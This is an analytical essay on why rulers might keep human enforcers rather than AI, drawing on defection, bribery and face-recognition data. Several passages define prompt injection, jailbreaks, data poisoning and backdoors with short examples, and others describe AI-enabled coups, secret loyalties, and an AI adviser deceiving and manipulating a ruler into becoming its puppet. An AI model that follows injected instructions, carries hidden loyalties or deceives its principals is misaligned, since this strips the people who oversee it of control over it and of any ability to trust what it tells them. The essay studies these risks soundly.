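# Adversarial manipulation of AI as a reason states keep human enforcers

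## Why would a ruler prefer machines to human enforcers, and what is the objection?

Every state relies on enforcers, the police officers, border officers, soldiers and intelligence officers who carry out coercive work for a ruler. Here, "ruler" means whoever directs the state's coercive forces, elected or not. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does parts of this work, such as matching faces on a street camera to a list of wanted people. Several writers expect it to take over much more, and expect many rulers to welcome the change because machines do not refuse orders, take bribes or join a coup out of conviction. One objection is that people can fool the machines, persuade them, corrupt the data they learn from or hack them, and a ruler who sees this may prefer to keep human enforcers.

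### How enforcers limit a ruler

No ruler can police a country alone. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari says the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its peak. Even with that many people, the regime could not keep track of everyone all the time.

Human enforcers have interests and consciences of their own. Social scientists call the difficulty of getting someone to serve your interests instead of their own a principal-agent problem, and it is worse when the agent is armed. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of a state that runs on AI, cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's point that rulers both need and fear their coercive institutions. A force strong enough to put down a revolt is usually strong enough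 to remove the ruler. Two old remedies still leave the ruler dependent on people. One is counterbalancing, which divides coercive power among several forces so that none can easily seize the state. The other, mentioned in the forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, is to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they control.

That dependence gives the population some protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, describes two ways this happens. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Whole organisations or single officers can also refuse particular orders. The case for machines and the objection to them both depend on how often enforcers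 actually refuse, change sides or sell their services, which is a question of fact.

### The case for machines

Feldstein (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, listed three advantages of AI for autocrats: it helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems, costs much less than older means of surveillance, and works particularly well against challengers from outside the regime. The loyalty claim is the one that matters for enforcers, because a ruler with cheap surveillance could still depend entirely on the officers who act on it.

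*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes two mechanisms that might make the loyalty claim true. First, Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that an automated police force needs far fewer people, so a commander who wants to monopolise force in an area has fewer officers to win over or, at the extreme, none. Second, machines do not hesitate as people can. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly building, staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle. He pulled it free and pointed it at her, but backed down after she asked whether he was not ashamed of himself. Shame would not have stopped a machine, and Tokson adds that a machine would not have leaked evidence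 of abuses afterwards.

The robots Tokson describes fall well short of this. Some Chinese police robots patrol public places and scan faces for wanted people, but when they find one, they only follow that person until human police arrive. Others knock suspects over or fire a net at them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers future AI that surpasses the best human experts and can run robots able to replace soldiers altogether. The research group argues that even dictators rely on others today, whereas AI of that kind could be loyal to one person. The ruler would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep the rest from intervening. Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, and expects pressure to build systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal head of the military and can demand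 obedience on that ground, and competition between armies or a war scare could push systems into service before anyone has settled whose orders come first.

This reasoning overlooks the difference between obedience and loyalty. A loyal bodyguard obeys the ruler, refuses everybody else, and has some chance of recognising an impostor. An obedient machine carries out any instruction that reaches it in a valid form and acts on whatever its sensors and data present as fact, so whether it serves the ruler depends on who can supply those instructions and that information. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that AI officials do not form independent power bases, engage in corruption or defy authority out of conviction "if successfully controlled", and the objection challenges that condition.

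Forethought concedes that militaries will be cautious about automation and that AI systems are currently hard to make robust against people who set out to break them. But it also warns that if a system's safeguards are weak, a military leader could persuade a law-abiding AI to support a coup. Both the ruler and the ruler's enemies can therefore exploit the weakness, and a ruler who plans something illegal may even count it as an advantage.

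### Manipulation, error and takeover

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately causing an AI system to fail or to serve someone other than its operator. Six kinds matter for enforcement.

- Spoofing makes a recognition system accept one person as another. Example: a wanted man goes through an automated border gate on a passport whose photograph blends his face with an accomplice's.
- Evasion prevents a system from detecting or recognising a person, act or message. Example: protesters in Hong Kong, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, recount, used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to frustrate cameras.
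- A jailbreak is input from a user that makes a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, break the rules its operator set. Example: an intelligence clerk gets the office assistant to summarise files above his clearance by presenting the request as an authorised drill.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model then follows them as if they came from its operator. Example: a smuggler adds a line in white type to a customs declaration, telling the screening model to rate the cargo as low risk.
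- Data poisoning plants material in the data a model learns from or consults, so that it later misbehaves. Example: a gang floods a police tip line with false reports, and the model that plans patrols sends them to the wrong district.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour or access, built into a system, that a chosen signal or person can use. Example: a supplier trains a camera system to ignore anyone who wears a certain badge.

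Manipulation differs from ordinary error because someone causes the mistake deliberately. Tokson notes that police in the United States have arrested people whom face recognition misidentified, an ordinary error that required no attacker. Such an arrest follows from a false positive, in which the system flags an innocent person; in a false negative, it misses a real target. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a regime can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Manipulation can produce both, but the attacker chooses the mistake. Suppose a border gate wrongly accepts one traveller in ten thousand. If its mistakes are random, that traveller is almost certainly harmless, but a smuggler who has learned how to cause the mistake can get through repeatedly. Accuracy in tests on ordinary travellers is therefore a poor guide to how well the gate will work against someone trying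 to beat it.

System takeover is also a separate matter, because the attacker hacks the cameras, networks or machines themselves, gaining control of them or a view into them, and doesn't have to deceive any AI. A foreign intelligence service that steals the password to a city's cameras sees what the police see, whether software or human guards are watching the screens. Takeover is therefore an argument against automation only to the extent that automation makes a takeover more harmful. It may make it much more harmful, since an attacker who hijacks an armed robot can use force rather than just watch. Forethought judged in 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to bring about a coup. It feared that if AI from a single project designed later systems in a hurry, they would share so much software that a few flaws would leave most of the armed forces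 vulnerable.

Some backdoors are a form of manipulation, such as a hidden trigger in what a model has learned, and others are a way to take over a device, such as a hidden login in a camera's software.

### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection has six premises.

1. AI systems that do enforcement work are open to adversarial manipulation.
2. A ruler's opponents can carry out such manipulation in practice, against systems in service and with the access and skill they actually have.
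3. The harm to the ruler exceeds the harm that disloyal or corrupt enforcers do.
4. Rulers know this and hold back from automation because of it.
5. Keeping human enforcers reduces the risk.
6. Better defences will not soon change this.

The strong conclusion is that rulers will go on relying on human enforcers, and that manipulation is the reason. It needs all six.

Without the second premise, the first describes only a laboratory result. A researcher may have a copy of the system and unlimited attempts, whereas a smuggler at a border gate may have one attempt and face prison if it fails. The third premise is a comparison, so showing that a gate can be fooled does not show that a ruler should prefer an officer, who may take a bribe to let the smuggler through. How people and machines rank may also depend on what the ruler considers the greater harm. A ruler worried about everyday leakage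 will count failures, while one worried about staying in power will look at the worst single failure.

The fourth premise is that rulers recognize the danger of manipulation and keep human officers because of it. Even a real danger won't affect a ruler's decision if the ruler doesn't notice it. A ruler may also keep officers for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as because the law requires them, the machines cost too much, or the jobs win support. Forethought suggests leaving any domestic insurrection by humans to a human army, and letting senior commanders reach large groups of autonomous weapons only through human subordinates. These proposals are meant to protect the public from the ruler, so a state that kept its soldiers by adopting them would not be evidence that its ruler feared manipulated machines.

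Human enforcers reduce the risk of manipulation, as the fifth premise claims, only if they can find out what is going on without relying on the manipulated machines. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army keeps its human soldiers, but most of its personnel come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack the system and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The others offer no serious opposition. The scenario is invented, but research on real coups gives the mechanism some support. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on work by Naunihal Singh for the view that military units decide whether to comply partly by visible signs of who is in control and whom others will back.

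Nobody can settle the sixth premise by pointing to today's failures. Anastasopoulos and Lian maintain that better AI will not make population-wide prediction work, partly because citizens change their behaviour once they learn which signals the police rely on. This reasoning applies fairly well to evasion but less well to a border gate, where there is only one fixed question to answer. They also accept that AI can confirm someone's identity when the state already has a suspect.

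A weaker conclusion needs fewer or weaker premises. If the claim is only that manipulation delays automation, the sixth premise is unnecessary, because the delay can end when defences improve, and the third need only be that the present risk is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the claim is that rulers will replace some enforcers and keep others, the third and fifth premises have to hold only for certain posts. A ruler might let software read number plates and still want people guarding the armoury. Both versions still require that opponents can manipulate the systems in practice and that rulers hold back from automating for that reason.

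### Harari's version: the ruler as puppet

Harari warns autocrats against AI on different grounds. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine from before the 2024 US election, he observes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts AI, he argues, takes on a subordinate "far more powerful than me" and has no chance of controlling it. In the Spotmedia interview, Harari adds that an autocrat who gives AIs too much power might become their puppet, and that centralised states are more vulnerable. An AI that had learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, whereas in an autocracy it would need to manipulate only one paranoid individual. According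 to a transcript of Harari's remarks from PDIS, a Taiwanese government digital office, all that is missing is for those at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

This danger differs from the one in the six premises, where an outsider deceives the machine and the ruler suffers because it works for someone else. In Harari's version, the machine itself deceives the ruler, with no outsider needed. Defences against one danger may do nothing about the other. Making a border gate impossible to spoof does not protect the ruler from a scheming AI adviser, and an honest adviser may still be misled by a report that an outsider has falsified. The dangers also arise in different places. Harari's is greatest where AI informs and advises the ruler, so it gives little reason to keep a human officer at a checkpoint.

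The Roman record does not clearly favour keeping people, either. The subordinates who brought down those emperors were generals, provincial governors and relatives, so the same history supports Feldstein's claim that a ruler gains by depending on fewer of them. Harari's argument also requires that an AI be harder to control than a general, which he asserts in these interviews without much argument. Forethought's "secret loyalties" are a more concrete version of part of the worry, in which a company executive could have AI systems built to appear to serve the state while working for the executive. To the ruler this might look just like Harari's puppetry, but a person would be in control, which makes it a backdoor and a case for the first premise. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, but expected this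 to become easier as AI took over the work of building AI.

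## How often do human enforcers refuse orders, change sides or take bribes?

Whether a ruler should worry more about manipulated machines or disloyal officers depends partly on how officers have behaved in the past. Political scientists have studied armies that faced mass protest closely enough to count cases. They know much less about bribery and espionage, because everyone involved has a reason to hide them and the existing figures measure different things.

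### Why protectors are dangerous

Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, writes that police and security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships but have too few people and too little equipment to stop tens of thousands of protesters. A ruler facing a crowd that large needs soldiers, and Svolik calls the risk that they will turn on the ruler a moral hazard. A ruler can avoid this hazard by keeping the army small and out of politics, but then has no backup when a crowd overwhelms the police. Tunisia's presidents accepted the risk of having no backup for decades, until the uprising that began in 2010 drove Zine El Abidine Ben Ali into exile.

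An army that a ruler depends on can gain without seizing power. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised the military budget and vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) argues from a model and data on many countries that armies are most likely to intervene when the threat from the masses is moderate. The army has little leverage when the threat is small, and the ruler concedes whatever it asks when the threat is very large. When the threat is moderate, each side tests how far the other will go, and sometimes one misjudges.

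*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) reduces the problem to a three-step game between a ruler and a general, with an outside threat that may be a foreign army or a revolt at home.

1. The ruler picks a general of competence θ and gives him resources m. The strength of his army is s = θm. He belongs to a social group that already gains b from the existing order, on a scale where 0 means death or prison and 1 means ruling in person.
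2. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, which costs him c. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, so the coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1). If it fails, he gets nothing.
3. A threat of size T arrives. If the general is still in place, as a loyal servant or as the new ruler, he defeats it with probability s/(s + T). If he loses, he again gets nothing.

A loyal general can therefore expect b × s/(s + T). A plotter has to win twice, so he can expect s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T), minus the cost c. Comparing the two amounts gives the condition for loyalty:

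T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

As an invented example, suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.2 and s is 4. The right-hand side then equals 2, so the general stays loyal if the threat is 2 or more. If the threat is 1, he expects 0.44 from a coup and 0.40 from loyalty, so he rebels. At a threat of 4, he expects 0.20 from a coup and 0.25 from loyalty, so he stays loyal. The greater threat keeps him loyal because the throne is worth little to someone who will probably lose it to invaders.

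The older worry that a strong army endangers its ruler still partly holds. If the ruler doubles the army's strength to 8, the enemy threat needed to keep the general loyal rises from 2 to about 7.6. With a threat of 4, the strongest army she can safely allow is about 5.5. In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by keeping the army below the limit for that threat, though the army may then be weaker than she needs to face the enemy.

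Coups happen in the model because the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. Suppose she believes the threat is 4 and allows an army of 5.5, while he can see that it is only 2. At that threat level the largest safe army is 4, so he rebels. If she guesses too low instead, he stays loyal but may lose to the enemy. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ignorance about the public. In a very repressive state people hide their discontent, so the ruler must decide whether to mobilise the security forces without knowing if there is any danger. Better surveillance could then protect a ruler from the general even if every soldier kept his job, while false reports from a manipulated system would leave the ruler more exposed.

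Scholars disagree on whether rulers should prefer loyal officers to able ones. Egorov and Sonin made the case for loyalty in 2011. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise it, an able minister is better at noticing that the enemy is weak and so has more reason to betray the ruler, while a less able one costs less to keep loyal. McMahon and Slantchev reply that ability is free to the ruler but resources are not, so she does better to hire the ablest general and give him fewer resources. Their reply works if a ruler can adjust an army's resources finely. That seems doubtful for a guard regiment in the capital, because a ruler either has one or does not.

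In practice, many rulers choose loyalty. Saddam Hussein staffed Iraq's internal security services overwhelmingly with people from Tikrit, his home area, and Muammar Qaddafi gave Libya's most sensitive posts to relatives. According to Chin, Song and Wright, in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, protesters are less likely to mount a major nonviolent uprising where such appointments have made the security forces personally loyal to the dictator. If an uprising does occur, those forces are more likely to repress it. Paine, in *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, treats a professional army as more effective against outsiders but says it may also let them take over. Professional officers, unlike the ruler's relatives, can often expect to keep their jobs under the next government.

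### How often armies abandon a ruler

In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) found 40 cases from 1946 to 2014 of what they call the dictator's endgame, in which mostly peaceful protesters demand that the ruler step down, the police fail to contain them, and the ruler turns to the army. They sorted the army's response into three kinds. In repression, the army uses large-scale violence against the protesters. In a loyalty shift, it declines to use such violence, either by staying in its barracks or by openly backing the protesters. In a coup, it removes the ruler.

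| Army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Coup | 6 | 6 (100%) |

Armies thus abandoned the ruler in 21 of the 40 cases. This rate covers only emergencies, so it doesn't show how likely an officer is to refuse an order. Croissant and colleagues began with 79 campaigns and dropped those without at least medium-scale repression, on the assumption that rulers call in the army only after the police have tried and failed. The count also leaves out every smaller protest that the police broke up unaided, and it treats each army as a single actor. Chinese soldiers fraternised with demonstrators in places in June 1989, but no intact unit joined them, so China counts as a case of repression.

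The 40 cases are also not independent of one another. Eleven of the fifteen loyalty shifts took place between 1982 and 1998, including four in communist Europe in 1989 and 1990, when each army could see what its neighbours were doing. From 2011 to 2014, only Tunisia's army shifted its loyalty, while Egypt's staged two coups and Burkina Faso's staged one. A ruler who extrapolated from 1989 would therefore have expected more refusals than occurred.

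Rulers often fell even when their armies obeyed. In 12 of the 19 cases where the army repressed the protests, the ruler still lost office within a year. Polish troops and police crushed a shipyard workers' revolt in 1970, but the party leader Władysław Gomułka's colleagues then removed him. In Thailand, the king intervened after soldiers fired on crowds in 1973 and 1992. Croissant and colleagues also cite a count of autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012. Coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of them, and nonviolent mass protest only 7 percent. Perfectly obedient machines would have saved few of these rulers unless the machines had also deprived insiders of the means to act.

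A larger dataset also links defection to defeat. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out a regime's orders as defections, leaving out routine individual cases. When the regime used violence against a campaign, defections more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success. Defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones.

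Those percentages cover only campaigns that won, so they do not measure how often security forces defect in general. They also mean that nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large defection. Cause and effect are hard to separate because Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to a campaign's end. Soldiers who change sides in the last week may do so because they already expect the campaign to win.

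Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, in *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), think such mixed results come from combining different kinds of disloyalty. Nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and side-switching are more common in violent campaigns. A ruler can survive some shirking, but may not survive if a brigade joins the rebels and brings its tanks.

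Rulers may also be getting better at keeping their enforcers loyal. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, by Chenoweth and Shay, reports that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001. More dependable security forces could explain this, but so could other changes, such as dissidents now committing violence more often on the margins of peaceful campaigns.

### Romania, Madagascar and Iran

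Romania in 1989 shows how quickly an obedient army can change sides. On 17 December soldiers in the city of Timișoara fired on demonstrators who opposed the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu. On 21 December a crowd that officials had assembled in Bucharest to cheer Ceaușescu booed him. The next day his defence minister died of a gunshot wound, the army went over to the protesters, and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. On 25 December, eight days after the shootings in Timișoara, soldiers tried and shot him and his wife. The vast network of informers run by the Securitate, his secret police, did not prevent this.

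East Germany's army stayed in its barracks. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) cites research that traces large-scale defections there to Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to intervene, which soldiers took as a sign that their government would lose. The German research institute GIGA, summarising case studies of East Germany, Burma and Sudan, blames the rulers for failing to promise their commanders credible rewards and to threaten severe enough punishment for disloyalty.

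The army unit CAPSAT, which handles personnel and administration, helped Andry Rajoelina take power in Madagascar by mutinying in 2009, then turned against him in 2025. That September, young people began protesting over water and electricity cuts, and the security forces responded with lethal violence. On 11 October CAPSAT urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters in the capital. Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking charge. In Croissant and colleagues' terms, a loyalty shift had become a coup. The case also closely fits Svolik's account of moral hazard, since Rajoelina knew from 2009 what the unit could do.

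Iran's forces obeyed orders to shoot protesters during the unrest that began in December 2025. According to *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*, a bulletin from the monitoring group Iran Human Rights, protests over economic conditions began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December and reached all 31 provinces and around 190 cities. The state's violence rose sharply on 8 January 2026. *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), which draws on interviews by the Center for Human Rights in Iran (CHRI) with people in smaller cities, describes explicit orders to shoot indiscriminately. These were given to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, to the Basij militia, and to plainclothes agents. The forces used live ammunition, military-grade weapons and knives. Small cities were easier for heavily armed forces to control, and their residents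 were easier to identify.

The death toll from the Iran protests is uncertain. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) documents at least 3,428 killings, compared with the official figure of 3,117, and the group believes the true number is much higher. It counted only cases that it verified directly or through two independent sources, in 15 provinces. Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026) quotes the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, on credible reports of thousands of deaths. Higher figures rest on weaker evidence. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, and Iran International, an opposition outlet, published a figure of 36,500 that it attributes to the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards. Even if the lowest figure is correct, a great many people carried out orders to kill.

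The government had regained control by 19 January, though protests resumed in western Iran and at universities in February, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 Iran massacres*. Officials kept carrying out the repression long after the shooting. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) reports that courts have sentenced at least 121 people to death over the January protests, and that in November the judiciary announced the execution of three men. Obedience at home did not protect Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, from foreign attack. Israeli and US airstrikes killed him on 28 February.

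Several explanations for the obedience are plausible, and nobody has tested them against each other. The Revolutionary Guards had privileges to lose. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention foreign Shia militias, whose members had fewer ties to the people in the streets. An internet blackout that had lasted two weeks by 22 January may have kept wavering units from learning about one another. Iran is strong evidence against assuming that conscience will stop human enforcers from committing a massacre. A ruler with forces this obedient has less to gain from machines that never refuse orders.

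An elected ruler cannot assume that every officer who refuses an order is disloyal. The South Korean soldiers who held their fire in 2024 were facing an order that the legislature was trying to overturn that same night. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) examines a harder situation in the United States, where a senior commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. The commander is then putting the public's constitutional rights over civilian control of the armed forces, which is also a constitutional principle. Such refusals are therefore hard to count as failures or successes of the system.

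### What rulers do about disloyalty, and what it costs

Rulers have several remedies, and most reduce one danger while increasing another. Counterbalancing, or setting up rival forces, is among the best studied. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces are more likely to defect during an uprising when the ruler has used a broad set of measures against coups. Dworschak explains that governments that fear their officers promote them based on family or religion, discourage joint exercises and make it hard for units to communicate. Soldiers in such an army resent their treatment. They can also tell that the army is poorly prepared to defeat a revolt, and most would rather not be on the losing side.

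The relationship between counterbalancing and defection may not be linear. Dworschak cites work by the political scientist Philipp Lutscher in which defection is most likely when there is very little or very much counterbalancing, and less likely at a medium level, where rival forces restrain each other as intended.

Dworschak argues that dividing the security forces does no harm if the purpose is specialisation. India keeps large mechanised forces against Pakistan and lighter, mobile ones against insurgents, with little fear of a coup. Each force is good at its task, expects to win and has little reason to change sides. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* reports that in an average country, moving from minimal to moderate specialisation lowers the likelihood of defection from 76 percent to 14 percent. These figures are a statistical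 model's estimates for a year in which an opposition campaign is under way, not the share of soldiers who defect.

The evidence from single countries is weaker than the statistical comparison across many countries. Dworschak illustrates his theory with Tunisia, whose army helped to suppress unrest in 1978 and 1984. He describes the army under President Habib Bourguiba as well funded and highly capable, while Svolik describes it as deliberately small and underequipped. Both use the army's condition to explain the soldiers' behaviour, but they can't both be right about what it was.

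A cheaper safeguard is to rotate senior officers between posts, which prevents them from building a following. Rotation can also separate a customs officer from the smugglers who have come to know him. But a new commander cannot easily tell which of his subordinates are unreliable, and Dworschak notes that constant rotation weakens oversight, which raises the risk that part of a force will defect.

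Rulers also recruit people whose fate is tied to their own. In Syria the Assad family favoured Alawis, members of a minority branch of Shia Islam, for key security posts. Svolik argues that Alawi officers had an incentive to fight for the regime's survival because they had reason to fear that all Alawis would fall with it. The policy secured loyalty by deepening the division between the regime and everyone else. After elite units attacked protesters in 2011, a significant number of other troops deserted and the country slid into civil war.

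Some rulers go further and use foreign troops, who have no relatives in the crowd. Bahrain's monarchy was close to collapse in 2011 when 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia saved it. But a ruler who relies on foreign troops depends on a foreign government, which can refuse to help, as the Soviet Union did with East Germany's leaders in 1989.

The most direct way for a ruler to keep enforcers loyal is to pay them. Svolik compares the businesses that the Egyptian and Syrian armies ran to the cash gifts that Roman emperors gave their guards. Such privileges give an army a strong interest in choosing the right side in an uprising, which may not be the ruler's. Egypt's generals were loyal to the arrangement more than to President Hosni Mubarak. They gave him up in 2011 and then tried to write their control of the military budget into the new constitution.

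### Bribes and betrayal

*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models two ways in which security agents can take advantage of a ruler. One, called politics, is to use their influence to take a share of the ruler's own gains from power. The other, called corruption, is to enrich themselves at the public's expense, for example through bribes, without directly reducing the ruler's gains. In the model, agents who can profit from corruption have less reason to work at preventing threats, so the ruler is less likely to survive than if politics were the only temptation. An agent who takes money from shopkeepers can hope to go on collecting it under the next government, while one who depends on a share of the ruler's gains needs the ruler to stay in power.

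How common bribery is depends on the enforcer's job. For the police, the best source is surveys of the public, since they include bribes that nobody reported. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, questioned nearly 20,000 people in 17 countries for its 2020 *Global Corruption Barometer* for Asia. Of those who had dealt with the police in the previous year, 23 percent had paid a bribe, the highest rate for any public service in the survey. The figure doesn't directly measure how many officers are corrupt, because a few officers at busy checkpoints can collect from many drivers. Many of these payments also have little to do with the ruler's security, which is threatened more by a fugitive who bribes his way through a roadblock than by a driver who pays to avoid a speeding ticket.

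Border officers have something more valuable to sell, and smugglers can pay far more than drivers can. In *Border Security* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 144 current or former Customs and Border Protection employees arrested or indicted for corruption from fiscal year 2005 to 2012. The cases included smuggling drugs and people. Courts had convicted 125 of the employees by October 2012. Customs and Border Protection employed about 60,000 people, so roughly three in every 10,000 were arrested or indicted each year.

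That rate is hundreds of times lower than the survey figure for police in Asia, but the two are hardly comparable, because the survey counts citizens who admitted paying bribes while the American rate counts officials whom investigators caught. The American rate would rise if investigators looked harder, even if no more officers took bribes. It also counts each officer equally, although one inspector who waves through a regular shipment for years does more damage than dozens who each do a single favour.

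Espionage is rarer still, and harder to detect. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a report for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. In 2015, more than four million people held or were eligible for US security clearances. Together, these figures suggest a yearly risk of less than one in a million. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the number of clearances changed over the decades, not everyone in the report held one, and spies who were never caught are left out.

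Frequency is also a poor measure of the harm, because even an intelligence service that is very rarely betrayed may lose its most important sources to one person. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He identified Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. He did this for money, using ordinary access to files.

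The remedies for corruption resemble those for disloyalty. Better pay gives officers more to lose if they are fired, but no salary can match what a trafficker will offer for one truck. A second agency can investigate the first, but its investigators may take bribes too. Requiring two officers to approve a decision forces a smuggler to corrupt both, but it also slows queues and increases the payroll. These measures reduce corruption but don't eliminate it, and most states appear to tolerate the rest.

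### Why defection spreads and bribery mostly does not

States can tolerate a steady rate of bribery because each bribe is largely a separate event. An officer who takes a bribe wants to keep it secret from his superiors, and usually from colleagues who might inform on him or demand a share. In some units everyone takes part and money passes up the chain of command, but even there nobody gains by making the bribes public.

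A soldier who refuses orders alone risks prison or execution, while one who refuses along with the whole regiment is fairly safe, so each soldier watches the others. Suppose an army has ten units. One will refuse to shoot whatever happens, a second will refuse once one other unit has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. The first refusal leads all the others to refuse, and the ruler loses the whole army. If the second unit instead waits until two others have refused, nobody follows the first, and the ruler survives. The two armies are almost identical, and an observer who questioned the soldiers beforehand would have found the same discontent in both.

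This would explain why defections surprise rulers and scholars, and why Romania's army could obey Ceaușescu one weekend and turn on him before the next. It also gives each side a reason to look like the likely winner. Peace Science Digest notes that defection can be partly self-fulfilling, because security forces join the side they expect to win and thereby help it win. A ruler can exploit this by having the most reliable unit shoot first, in view of the others.

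An officer who takes bribes doesn't have to wait for a particular moment to act. If he sells passage through a border gate, he needs it to stay closed to anyone who hasn't paid, so he has a small financial interest in the survival of the state he is cheating.

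## How easily can people fool face recognition at borders and in the street?

An automated border gate can't be bribed, so a smuggler who used to pay an officer has to fool the gate or find another route. The difficulty of fooling it bears on the first two premises of the objection, that manipulation is possible and that people with ordinary skill and access can manipulate systems in use. Face recognition is a good test case because states already use it in place of an officer's check and researchers have been attacking it for about a decade.

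A traveller on someone else's passport depends on spoofing, while a wanted man in a crowd depends on evasion.

### How a system compares two faces

A camera takes a picture, and software straightens the face and brings the image into a standard form. A trained model then converts the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that usually has several hundred entries. The model gives similar lists for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. To compare two lists, a and b, many systems use a measure called cosine similarity:

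similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top part multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom part cancels out their overall size. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score about 0. The system reports a match when the score reaches a threshold the operator chooses.

In this invented example, a gate compares the face of whoever stands in front of it with the photograph in a passport.

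| Person at the gate | Score | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport holder, recent photo | 0.95 | opens | opens | opens |
| Passport holder, nine-year-old photo | 0.88 | opens | opens | stays shut |
| Look-alike with the holder's passport | 0.80 | opens | stays shut | stays shut |
| Stranger with the holder's passport | 0.30 | stays shut | stays shut | stays shut |

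The lowest threshold lets the look-alike through, while the highest stops him by a wide margin but also turns away an honest traveller who has aged. A busy airport has thousands of honest travellers for every impostor, so its managers will feel pressure to keep the threshold low.

A street camera compares each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist. If 50,000 people walk past in a day and the list has 1,000 names, the system makes 50 million comparisons. A threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 would then produce about 5,000 false alarms. The police therefore need a much stricter threshold than a border gate does, and a stricter threshold makes it easier for a wanted person to avoid a match.

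### Look-alikes, masks and false video

An impostor needs no equipment to borrow a similar-looking person's passport. In its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 commercial systems that match a selfie to an identity document. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that, for the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people as between people paired at random. An impostor can choose whose passport to carry, so a system that wrongly accepts one random stranger in 10,000 might accept one well-chosen impostor in about 900. Only one vendor, Paravision,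 kept the false match rate below one in 10,000 even for similar faces.

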